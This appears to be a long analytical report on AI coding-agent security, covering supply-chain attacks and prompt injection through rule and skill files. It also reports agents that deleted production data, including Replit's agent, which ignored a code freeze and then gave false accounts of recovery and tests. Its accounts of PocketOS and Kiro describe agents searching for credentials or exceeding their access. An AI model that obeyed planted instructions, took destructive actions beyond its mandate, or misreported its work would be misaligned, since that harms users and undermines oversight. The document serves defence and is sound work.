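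Khan had already noticed signs of tampering in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the bug sorter the most obvious way in, but could not establish that the intruder used it. The case shows that the sorter could expose the publishing credentials, and the thief probably got them that way.

StepSecurity's automated monitor flagged the Cline release after 14 minutes because it came from a user account instead of Cline's normal publishing workflow. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the release stayed available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Automated systems probably made some of those downloads, so the number of people affected may be lower.

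The only change in the new version was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate personal agent. Cline maintains that this posed no security risk and that nobody took any user data. Likhith says OpenClaw is dangerous to install on someone's machine without asking, because it runs permanently in the background and can access files, credentials and the terminal. Likhith's view is more convincing, although the version the script would have fetched already had a fix for the critical flaw he mentions. Cline's users were also lucky, because an attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware like that in the Nx attack.

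### Miasma, mid-2026

Miasma is a worm that steals credentials from an infected machine and uses them to copy itself into every repository the victim can change. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) traces it to an earlier worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, which the hacking group TeamPCP released to the public in mid-May. On 1 June, security firms reported Miasma in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages.

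On 19 May, someone with a stolen token uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's Python package durabletask, which had about 417,000 downloads a month, within 35 minutes. The malicious versions were gone within hours, but on 5 June an attacker used the same contributor's account to add five files to the project's GitHub repository. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes one as the malware and the other four as settings for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code. Downloading the project did no harm, but opening it in any of these tools could start the malware.

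In most of these tools, the attacker's command could run without any decision by the model. Claude Code and Gemini CLI can both run a set command whenever a session starts, and the attacker's settings used this feature. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented this. VS Code, which people can use without any AI, has a similar feature. Only the Cursor file relied on the model following a written instruction.

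GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds that day, hours after the attacker added the files. The malicious change that Kurmi analyses was in a single repository. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) describes all 73 as compromised, which the evidence doesn't establish. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* attributes the shutdown to GitHub's automated abuse system and says the system probably selected repositories by owner. At the time, OpenSourceMalware called the connection with Miasma circumstantial, whereas Kurmi treats the attack as part of the same campaign.

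The automated system seems to have detected the problem first, and many developers found out when their builds stopped working. The disabled repositories included a component that companies use to deploy software to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft has since restored the repositories. It told a small number of customers that they might have downloaded affected content, but The National CIO Review's *Microsoft Disables Dozens of GitHub Repos After Security Breach* notes that the company had not disclosed how many repositories or users the attack affected, or how long the malicious files were available.

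### Planted instructions that become system commands

The Cursor file and Cline's bug sorter raise the question of how often coding agents obey instructions planted in the material they read. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 314 attacks on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In each test, the researchers gave the assistant a poisoned rule file and a normal programming task in one of five real projects, then recorded which commands it ran. Rule files contain coding guidelines, and developers often download them from strangers.

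The attacks succeeded in 41% to 84% of cases, with similar rates across programming languages. Hijacked assistants searched for cloud credentials, created user accounts and changed login settings. They also adapted their approach. For example, one assistant told to find cloud credentials started by searching the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home folder because the full search was slow. These assistants look much more capable than the agents in the Nx attack, but Liu and colleagues worked with correctly configured tools, while the Nx malware had to use whatever it found on the victims' machines.

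These rates were measured on 2025 tools and models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and should not be applied to current ones. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding test of February 2026. Attacks through rule files may remain harder to prevent, though, because developers add these files for the agent to obey, and an agent that ignored them would defeat their purpose. The same is true of skill files, which teach an agent a task.

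Blocking a coding assistant's access to the terminal gives only partial protection. Liu and colleagues found that an assistant without this access could still write harmful commands into the project's source code, for the developer to run later. They also list flaws in commercial products that defeated the products' safeguards. In Claude Code, a poisoned settings file could run code before the developer saw the prompt about whether to trust the project. In Copilot, injected text could switch on automatic approval of commands.

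### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for a person or an agent to install it. Programmers call this "slopsquatting", after "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled names.

*We Have a Package for You!*, released by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues in 2024 and presented at a security conference in 2025, is the largest measurement of how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. The researchers had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came up again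 in all ten repetitions. This repetition matters more to an attacker than the overall rate, because an attacker gains nothing by registering a name that models never recommend again.

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security firm Lasso, showed in 2024 that people install such packages. He registered an empty package under a name that models kept inventing, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. His package was harmless, and none of the three attacks above used an invented name.

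Agents both lower and raise the risk. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can then look up the right name. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error. Checking that the package exists doesn't help in that case. Its age, download history and publisher are better evidence. Newer models may well invent fewer names, but the 5.2% figure doesn't show whether they do, because the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested are now several generations old.

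### Defences that already existed

Many of the gaps behind these attacks were already known. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation has warned since 2021 against running outsiders' code under the type of workflow trigger that Nx used, but GitHub still provides the trigger without a guardrail. Attackers had exploited the trigger before. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* names it as a root cause of the attack on Kong Ingress Controller, where a dangerous workflow had survived on an old branch, as it had at Nx. In February 2023 GitHub made workflow permissions read-only by default, but only for new repositories. Nx still had the older, broader setting, which the attacker needed.

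Nx's maintainers could have changed that setting themselves. GitHub could have protected every older project at once, though doing so would have broken some workflows. It left the decision to maintainers, who often didn't know they had a choice.

Cline could have denied its bug sorter shell access, since sorting reports requires little more than reading them. Khan points out that the security firm Aikido had published research describing the same configuration before the attack. Cline has removed the sorter and says any replacement will be unable to run commands.

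Under trusted publishing, a registry gives a project's publishing workflow a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no permanent token to steal. PyPI has offered it since 2023. npm introduced it only weeks before the Nx attack, so Nx had little time to switch. Cline had more time, and according to Likhith its earlier releases had used trusted publishing, but its old token still worked. Trusted publishing protects a project only once the maintainers have disabled its old tokens.

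GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter rules in September 2025. By the end of that year it had revoked npm's old permanent tokens and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days. These changes reduce the danger from forgotten tokens, but they would not have protected Cline, because someone published the unauthorised version only 58 days after Cline set up the bug sorter.

**Publishing rules.** npm also supports provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The malicious versions of Nx and Cline lacked it, which is how people could tell that something was wrong, but npm let users install them anyway. If npm had refused unsigned releases from projects that normally sign them, it would have blocked both. That rule would not have blocked Miasma's Red Hat packages. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that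 the worm abused Red Hat's legitimate publishing workflow, so more than 90 malicious versions carried authentic signatures. Provenance shows which workflow built a package, but not whether someone hijacked that workflow. Nx now also requires a person to approve every release with a second login factor, which makes such an attack harder.

Pinning a package means installing one exact version instead of whichever is newest. Pinning was available long before these attacks, and it protected people from the bad versions of Nx and Cline as long as they didn't update. It wouldn't have helped a developer who opened the poisoned durabletask project. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to keep the pinned versions up to date.

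A waiting period is a looser form of the same idea. StepSecurity sells a check that by default rejects any npm package less than two days old, reasoning that most attacks are discovered within a day. That would have been long enough for Nx and Cline, since the bad versions of both were removed within hours. If everybody waited, attacks might go unnoticed, as it was a user who raised the alarm about Nx. But an automated scanner flagged Cline's release within 14 minutes, without any user having to fall victim first. Projects would still need a way to let urgent fixes through.

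The easiest missed defense was making sure that stolen credentials stopped working. Leaked Nx tokens remained valid for days, Cline deleted the wrong token, and Microsoft's attacker returned through an account already compromised in May. Preventing these failures required no new technology, and they had little to do with AI. Cline now tests whether old credentials still work instead of relying on a management page.

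Nx required human review of every change, which is the usual answer to worries about code that agents write, but its reviewers still approved the dangerous workflow. Jha and colleagues cite research in which developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. They also cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications made largely by AI. The audit had no comparison group, so it can't show that people would have done better.

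Review is also less effective for packages. A reviewer sees that the project now uses a new package but usually not the code inside it, and an agent that installs the package has run its installation script before anyone reviews the change. Review is better suited to the kind of change that the attacker made to durabletask, which was described as a change to the program but consisted entirely of new settings files and a script. A second person who had to approve it would have had a good chance of noticing the problem if they knew that such settings can run code.

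## OpenClaw, a personal agent adopted within weeks

OpenClaw, which the unauthorised Cline release installed, is a free, open-source personal agent. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and Teams, and acts through the accounts the user connects. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began it as a weekend project, and Willison (2026) dates its first code to 25 November 2025. Steinberger called it Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, until Anthropic objected. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

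OpenClaw works with services including email, calendars, smart-home devices and food delivery, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* says it can also run commands, manage files and use websites that its owner has access to. To do this, it requests users' passwords and keys, which the University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026) describes as "effectively the keys to their digital lives". Many users leave it running day and night on a Mac mini, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

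A typical installation therefore has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, text from strangers and ways to send data out), and it keeps working while its owner sleeps. It could also leak data without an attacker. According to OpenClaw's own history, on 3 December 2025, eight days after the first code, the agent listed the folders in a home directory and posted the list in a group chat.

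### How fast it spread

The best-dated measure of OpenClaw's adoption is its number of GitHub stars, which people give to projects they like or want to follow. According to the post that announced its final name, OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars and had drawn two million visitors in one week. The number of stars nearly doubled in the next 16 days. It then took more than six months to double again, reaching about 388,000 in late August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

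Stars measure interest, and estimates of actual use vary widely. The lowest, from the University of Hong Kong, was based on download counts and put OpenClaw at 300,000 to 400,000 users in early February, which is still a lot for a program that was ten weeks old. *Agents Unleashed* put installations in the millions within days. In the summer, OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million new installations a week but didn't explain how it counted them.

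Steinberger was the only person in charge of OpenClaw for most of those ten weeks. At the end of January, he wrote that the project had grown far beyond what he could maintain alone and that he had begun adding maintainers in the previous few days. By mid-February, some 600 people had contributed code, but someone still had to check it.

### Flaws, fixes and warnings

By default, only someone using the same computer can open OpenClaw's control panel. Some users put theirs on the open internet, and security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of them with a search engine for connected devices, according to Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide*. Most of the panels that Censys later found required a token for access, so its totals include many installations that a stranger could reach but not control.

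A more serious flaw affected people who had configured everything correctly. The control panel accepted a server address from a link and sent its login token there, so a user who clicked a malicious link could give a stranger control of the agent. Keeping the panel off the internet didn't help, because the user's browser made the connection. Ethiack's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* describes how the firm's automated hacking agent found the flaw. (RCE, remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's machine.) The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the fix to 30 January.

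OSV's *CVE-2026-25593* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes an earlier serious flaw that let another program on the same machine run commands through OpenClaw without logging in. Version 2026.1.20 fixed it, apparently around 20 January judging by its number, but the public entry didn't appear until 6 February.

The dates of the official reactions are less certain, because they come from secondary sources. OpenClaw Hub's *CVE-2026-25253 Explained* lists an emergency advisory from Belgium's cybersecurity centre and an alert from the Chinese authorities. Assindo blog's *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) mentions bans by major South Korean technology companies in the first two weeks of February.

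| Date | Days since first code | Spread | Problems and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | 0 | First code | |
| About 20 January 2026 | 56 | | First known fix for a serious flaw |
| 23 January | 59 | | First exposed control panels found; more than 900 counted |
| 26 January | 62 | | One-click flaw found |
| 30 January | 66 | 100,000 stars | One-click flaw fixed |
| 31 January | 67 | 21,639 reachable installations, from about 1,000 less than a week before | |
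| 1 February | 68 | | First count of malicious skill files |
| 2 February | 69 | | First government warning (Belgium) |
| 3 February | 70 | Estimated 300,000–400,000 users | |
| 7 February | 74 | | Scanning of skill files announced |
| By 14 February | 81 at most | | First company bans |
| 15 February | 82 | 196,000 stars | |
| 26 August | 274 | 388,000 stars | |

The first government warning came 69 days after the first code, but few people used the agent for most of that time. The warning came ten days after the discovery of the exposed panels. The fix for the one-click flaw took four days, and scanning of skill files began six days after the first count of malicious ones. Cline, by comparison, left a private report of its flaw unresolved for 39 days.

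A slow reaction therefore explains little of what went wrong here. The number of reachable installations grew about twentyfold in roughly the same week that Ethiack found the one-click flaw and Steinberger fixed it. Anthropic can update a filter for all its users at once, but each OpenClaw owner had to install the new version, and warnings help only the owners who read them. Censys counted 63,070 reachable installations on 31 March, according to longform.social, nearly three times its January figure. SecurityScorecard, another security firm, had reported 135,000 in February. The two firms use comparable methods but weren't counting the same thing, so their figures don't show a fall between February and March.

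The services around OpenClaw added to the exposure. Moltbook, a social network where agents post and reply to one another, opened on 27 January, and many of the agents on it had access to their owners' private data. By 19 February, SecurityWeek had reported on a tool for securing OpenClaw that covered "Moltbook-style exposure" as a known type of incident.

### The skill marketplace

OpenClaw learns new tasks from skills, which it gets mostly from a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a folder with a main text file that explains in ordinary language when and how to do something, such as managing a calendar. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The agent loads a skill when a task requires it and then works with its usual permissions.

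In the early months almost anyone could publish a skill. Liu and colleagues note that it took only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no signature or security review. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes how O'Reilly tested this in late January by uploading a skill with a back door. He inflated its download count to more than 4,000 to make it look popular, and within eight hours it had reached 16 developers in seven countries, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

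Criminals also uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills there and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. A single campaign accounted for 335 of them, so the percentage mostly reflects how much one group could upload before anyone stopped it.

Other counts differ partly because they measure different things. The security firm Snyk found critical problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills, but that figure includes skills that handle credentials carelessly as well as malicious ones. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 98,380 skills from community registries that confirmed only 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. Someone picking a skill at random would probably have been safe in most registries,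 but an attacker who can fake a malicious skill's popularity can draw users to it.

### Why instructions are harder to check than code

In February OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check every skill on its marketplace, ClawHub. OpenClaw says ClawHub packs each skill into one file and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, to check whether VirusTotal has already analysed it. If not, a language model reads the whole package and summarises what it would do. ClawHub approves skills the model judges benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones but leaves them available, and blocks those it judges malicious. It repeats the scan every day.

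Fingerprints work well against malware that attackers reuse unchanged, but they are of little use against instructions, because an attacker can reword the same request, and changing even one word produces a new fingerprint. OpenClaw conceded in the announcement that a skill that misdirects an agent in plain language won't match any virus signature.

Scanners can also run a suspicious program in isolation and watch what it does. Instructions are harder to test because their effect depends on the model that reads them, the rest of its prompt and its permissions. A skill that has no effect on one model may work on another. The wording often isn't suspicious either. A skill for deploying software may legitimately need to read a cloud credential, and it differs from a skill that steals one only in where it sends the credential. ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026), a May report on one skill,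 states that ClawHub's scanner doesn't run the skills at all.

Using a language model as the inspector helps catch new wordings, but the model also reads the untrusted author's text and may be misled by it. It also wrongly marks some skills as suspicious. Authors' appeals against these mistakes made up around 460 of the more than 700 moderation cases that ClawHub's team closed in one month in the spring.

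Most attacks so far include conventional malware, which the scanner can find. Liu and colleagues report that 91% of the malicious skills Snyk confirmed combined such malware with planted instructions. If scanning removes those skills, attackers will have more reason to rely on instructions alone.

### How often agents obey a malicious skill

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues measured what happens when such a file gets past the checks. They took 471 Linux commands from a library that security teams use to imitate real attacks and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a setup step that had to come first. They then asked two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of the files.

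Gemini CLI accepted the malicious step in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%, depending on how the researchers scored ambiguous cases. Which model had written the description made little difference. The agents explicitly recognised a threat in only 2% of the 5,629 completed runs. Attacks that failed usually did so because the agent overlooked the step or moved on without committing to it. Qwen Code accepted only 38.5% of commands that would send data out, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

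"Went along" here means the agent said it would run the command. The researchers could confirm in only one case that a command had run. They attribute this to a two-minute limit and a restrictive sandbox, which often stopped the agent before it could finish. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the commands would have succeeded without those limits.

Every action was approved in advance, so no person or automated reviewer could intervene. The request also told the agents to look at the available skills first and to carry out the necessary steps without asking. Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound because real attackers could be subtler, but these conditions probably raised the rates. The scoring was also unreliable for Qwen Code, where the three small models that judged the runs gave estimates of 22%, 72% and 95%. A researcher who labelled a sample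 without seeing the models' votes estimated about 71%.

The study didn't test OpenClaw, and it covered only one task and one way of presenting the attack. It is good evidence that these two agents, when left to approve their own actions, rarely question a setup step in a skill file. It doesn't show how often people download such a file, or how newer models and agents with an active reviewer would respond.

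### The maintainers' reply

Steinberger thinks much of the criticism is unfair. In a post from the spring, OpenClaw counted 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Many were simply about the agent running commands, which is its purpose. The maintainers judged the reports themselves, but they still published 535, nearly five a day.

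Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He points out that the researchers had turned off the guardrails and used no sandbox, and that OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent. Anyone who shares an agent with people they don't trust also gives them the agent's access.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that strangers could give the agent orders in a group chat, but it doesn't address prompt injection. An agent that serves only one trusted person still reads that person's email, and strangers write much of it. When the project adopted the name OpenClaw, it acknowledged that prompt injection was an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

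Users have good reason to want an agent they control. The owner decides which model it uses, where its files stay and what it may do, while a company that hosts an agent can change any of these. Steinberger wants OpenClaw to serve people who want "a way to own their data". Open code also lets outsiders look for flaws, as Ethiack did. But the agent still sends text to an outside company unless the model runs locally too, and the owner takes on work that a hosting company's security staff would otherwise do, which many of OpenClaw's early users evidently weren't prepared for.

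### What had changed by late 2026

OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenClaw passed to a non-profit foundation with paid staff, and OpenAI is one of the foundation's major donors. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions, but a second person now works on releases with him, and each release must pass automated tests.

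OpenClaw's blog lists further changes. Nvidia and Tencent have added their own scanners to ClawHub, and each skill has a card showing what it does and where it came from. An optional reviewer checks commands before they run. The security firm Trail of Bits has audited the code through an OpenAI programme, and companies can choose a slower-moving release or an enterprise edition. Microsoft has built its own product on OpenClaw.

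In March, SecurityWeek reported a flaw that let malicious websites take over an agent by guessing its password. In May, it reported four more that an attacker could combine to steal credentials and escape the sandbox.

The foundation has had more trouble with the default settings. Its maintainers told GitHub that when they tightened the limits on what the agent could reach, users complained, but looser limits risked security incidents. Version 2.0 offers sandboxing and approval for individual requests, but Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation* reports that both are off by default. People who installed the agent because it was easy are the most likely to leave them off and the least likely to notice when something goes wrong.

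## Agents that destroyed data they were allowed to touch

An AI agent can do serious damage without any attacker. In several cases since mid-2025, agents working on ordinary jobs have deleted live data, using permissions their users had given them or left accessible to them.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days in July 2025 using it to build an app that held records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. He had declared a "code freeze", a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent to do nothing without his approval. SaaStr says he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. On 18 July Lemkin announced that the agent had deleted the whole database.

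When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it may have produced a plausible guess. That lack of access doesn't explain Lemkin's other complaints, which included invented data, false test results and a database of 4,000 fictional people.

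The model ran destructive commands that nobody had asked for, then gave false information about the damage. No safeguard separated testing from live use. The app's preview and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent could reach the real records while it was still building and testing the app.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes that included separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation. Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes, because it would have protected Lemkin's records whatever the agent did. Replit now gives every newly published app its own live database, though users with an older type of development database have to turn this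 on when they publish. The planning mode does less, because it lets a user discuss ideas safely but doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent is back at work. On 20 July Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, and seconds later the agent broke his latest one.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

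A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for a token that would let it do so, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a request that deleted the volume, including PocketOS's live database, in nine seconds.

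The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, which keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, later recovered all the data.

The model chose a drastic remedy for a small problem, used a key meant for something else and didn't check what the volume contained. Several missing safeguards turned this into a disaster:

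- **A broad credential.** Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the account. He complains that Railway offers nothing narrower. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that users could already limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the easiest path produced the broadest token. Apart from a scheme for outside apps, the options he lists restrict where a token works and not which operations it allows, so Crane's complaint partly stands.
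- **Immediate deletion.** On Railway's website, a deleted volume stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The interface for programs, which the agent used, deleted it at once and asked for no confirmation.
- **Backups within reach.** Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so a single request removed both.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the backups.

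Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, The Verge advises readers to treat details from the chatbot with caution. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text in its prompt, and the explanation can be wrong about the cause. The same applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked". Better evidence comes from Railway, which confirmed that the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume.

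### Why an instruction is not an access control

Lemkin's freeze and PocketOS's safety rules were both text in a prompt, which can make a forbidden action less likely but can't rule it out. As Crane put it, "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Access controls are enforced by other software, such as a database that refuses any request the credential doesn't permit, however the model has interpreted its instructions.

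Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an instruction. The model ignored the instruction in 38 reports, and in 28 the harness had removed the instruction while shortening the prompt (some reports involve both). Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but they still can't follow those the harness has removed.

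Some technical barriers are also weaker than they look. Many harnesses filter commands by their wording, but several different commands can delete the same file. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in 52 reports. Agents are built to try another way when something fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means to such an agent. A database login without the right to delete is much harder to get round, because the limit applies to every command that uses the login.

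*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent can go beyond its task without exceeding its permissions. An agent with permission to edit customer records can also ruin them, so the user needs both access controls and a way to undo the agent's work. Of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish the outcome, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

YoloFS is a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command has altered. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less attention from the user. YoloFS covers files on the user's own machine. Railway's 48-hour delay provides similar protection for a remote database.

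### Approval by habit

An approval step seems to fill the remaining gap, since a person can judge whether an action serves the task. Its weakness is approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention, as Anthropic's paid testers did in longer sessions.

Many users no longer approve individual actions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. As of June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands to run without approval.

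*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers that August and September. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful code review would not have saved either database, because an agent can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to make people careful. However, heavy users may simply hear about more incidents, and the sample wasn't representative.

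*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, so automatic approval isn't always neglect. This approach can work well on a long task, but a nine-second deletion is too fast for anyone to stop.

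Even an attentive person may not have enough information to judge a request. Zhong and colleagues point out that prompts show the command but not its effects. The PocketOS request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, so most people reading it wouldn't have known that the volume held the live database.

One remedy is for agents to ask for approval less often, so that each request gets more attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%, but the approach is only as safe as the sandbox's configuration. Cursor's makers have also moved towards automated review. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, argue that asking too often creates its own safety problem.

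When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent met a login error and began searching through files for other credentials. The reviewer is designed to block this behaviour, which closely resembles the PocketOS case.

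### Kiro and the case for ordinary error

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to Reuters' summary of the report in The Standard, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees cited in the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, said that AI tools received the same permissions as the person running them. The engineers also hadn't needed the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

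Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also denies that a second incident, involving another of its agents, affected AWS. It calls that claim "entirely false", but a senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

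Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems only after the incident, although giving an agent its operator's full permissions was an obvious risk. The new rule addresses the permissions and would also catch a human mistake.

There is a good case that all three losses were ordinary operations failures. Shared databases, access keys with too many permissions and untested backups caused trouble long before AI agents. Conventional automation can also do far more harm. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage took ChatGPT offline. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon attributed the 15-hour outage to a bug in its automation software. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of 290 reports, harness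 failures contributed to 218 and model failures to 168, so at least 96 involved both.

Agents do change the risk, though, partly through their speed. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's claim about Claude Code from September 2026. A script can delete files just as fast, but somebody writes it beforehand and can test it, whereas an agent composes its commands as it goes. Agents also improvise in ways that system designers didn't expect of people. An engineer with a failing login in a test environment would probably ask a colleague before searching unrelated files for a key. (In security tests, agents have gone much further beyond their tasks, and some reached outside organisations.) Abdelwahab adds that people who notice a mistake usually stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and sometimes make things worse.

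Misleading reports may be the least familiar problem. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. Employees hide mistakes too, but a user who hasn't done the work may have no source of information except the agent's report. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a report.

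Many of these users also have little experience of running live systems. Replit advertises to people with no coding skills, who are unlikely to ask whether test and live data share a database. The old safeguards would have prevented most of the damage in all three cases, so the objection is right about the remedy. But agents make it more dangerous to go without those safeguards, and they bring in people who don't know that they need them. (Who must pay for such losses is a separate legal question.)

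*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a Swedish reality show's new season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

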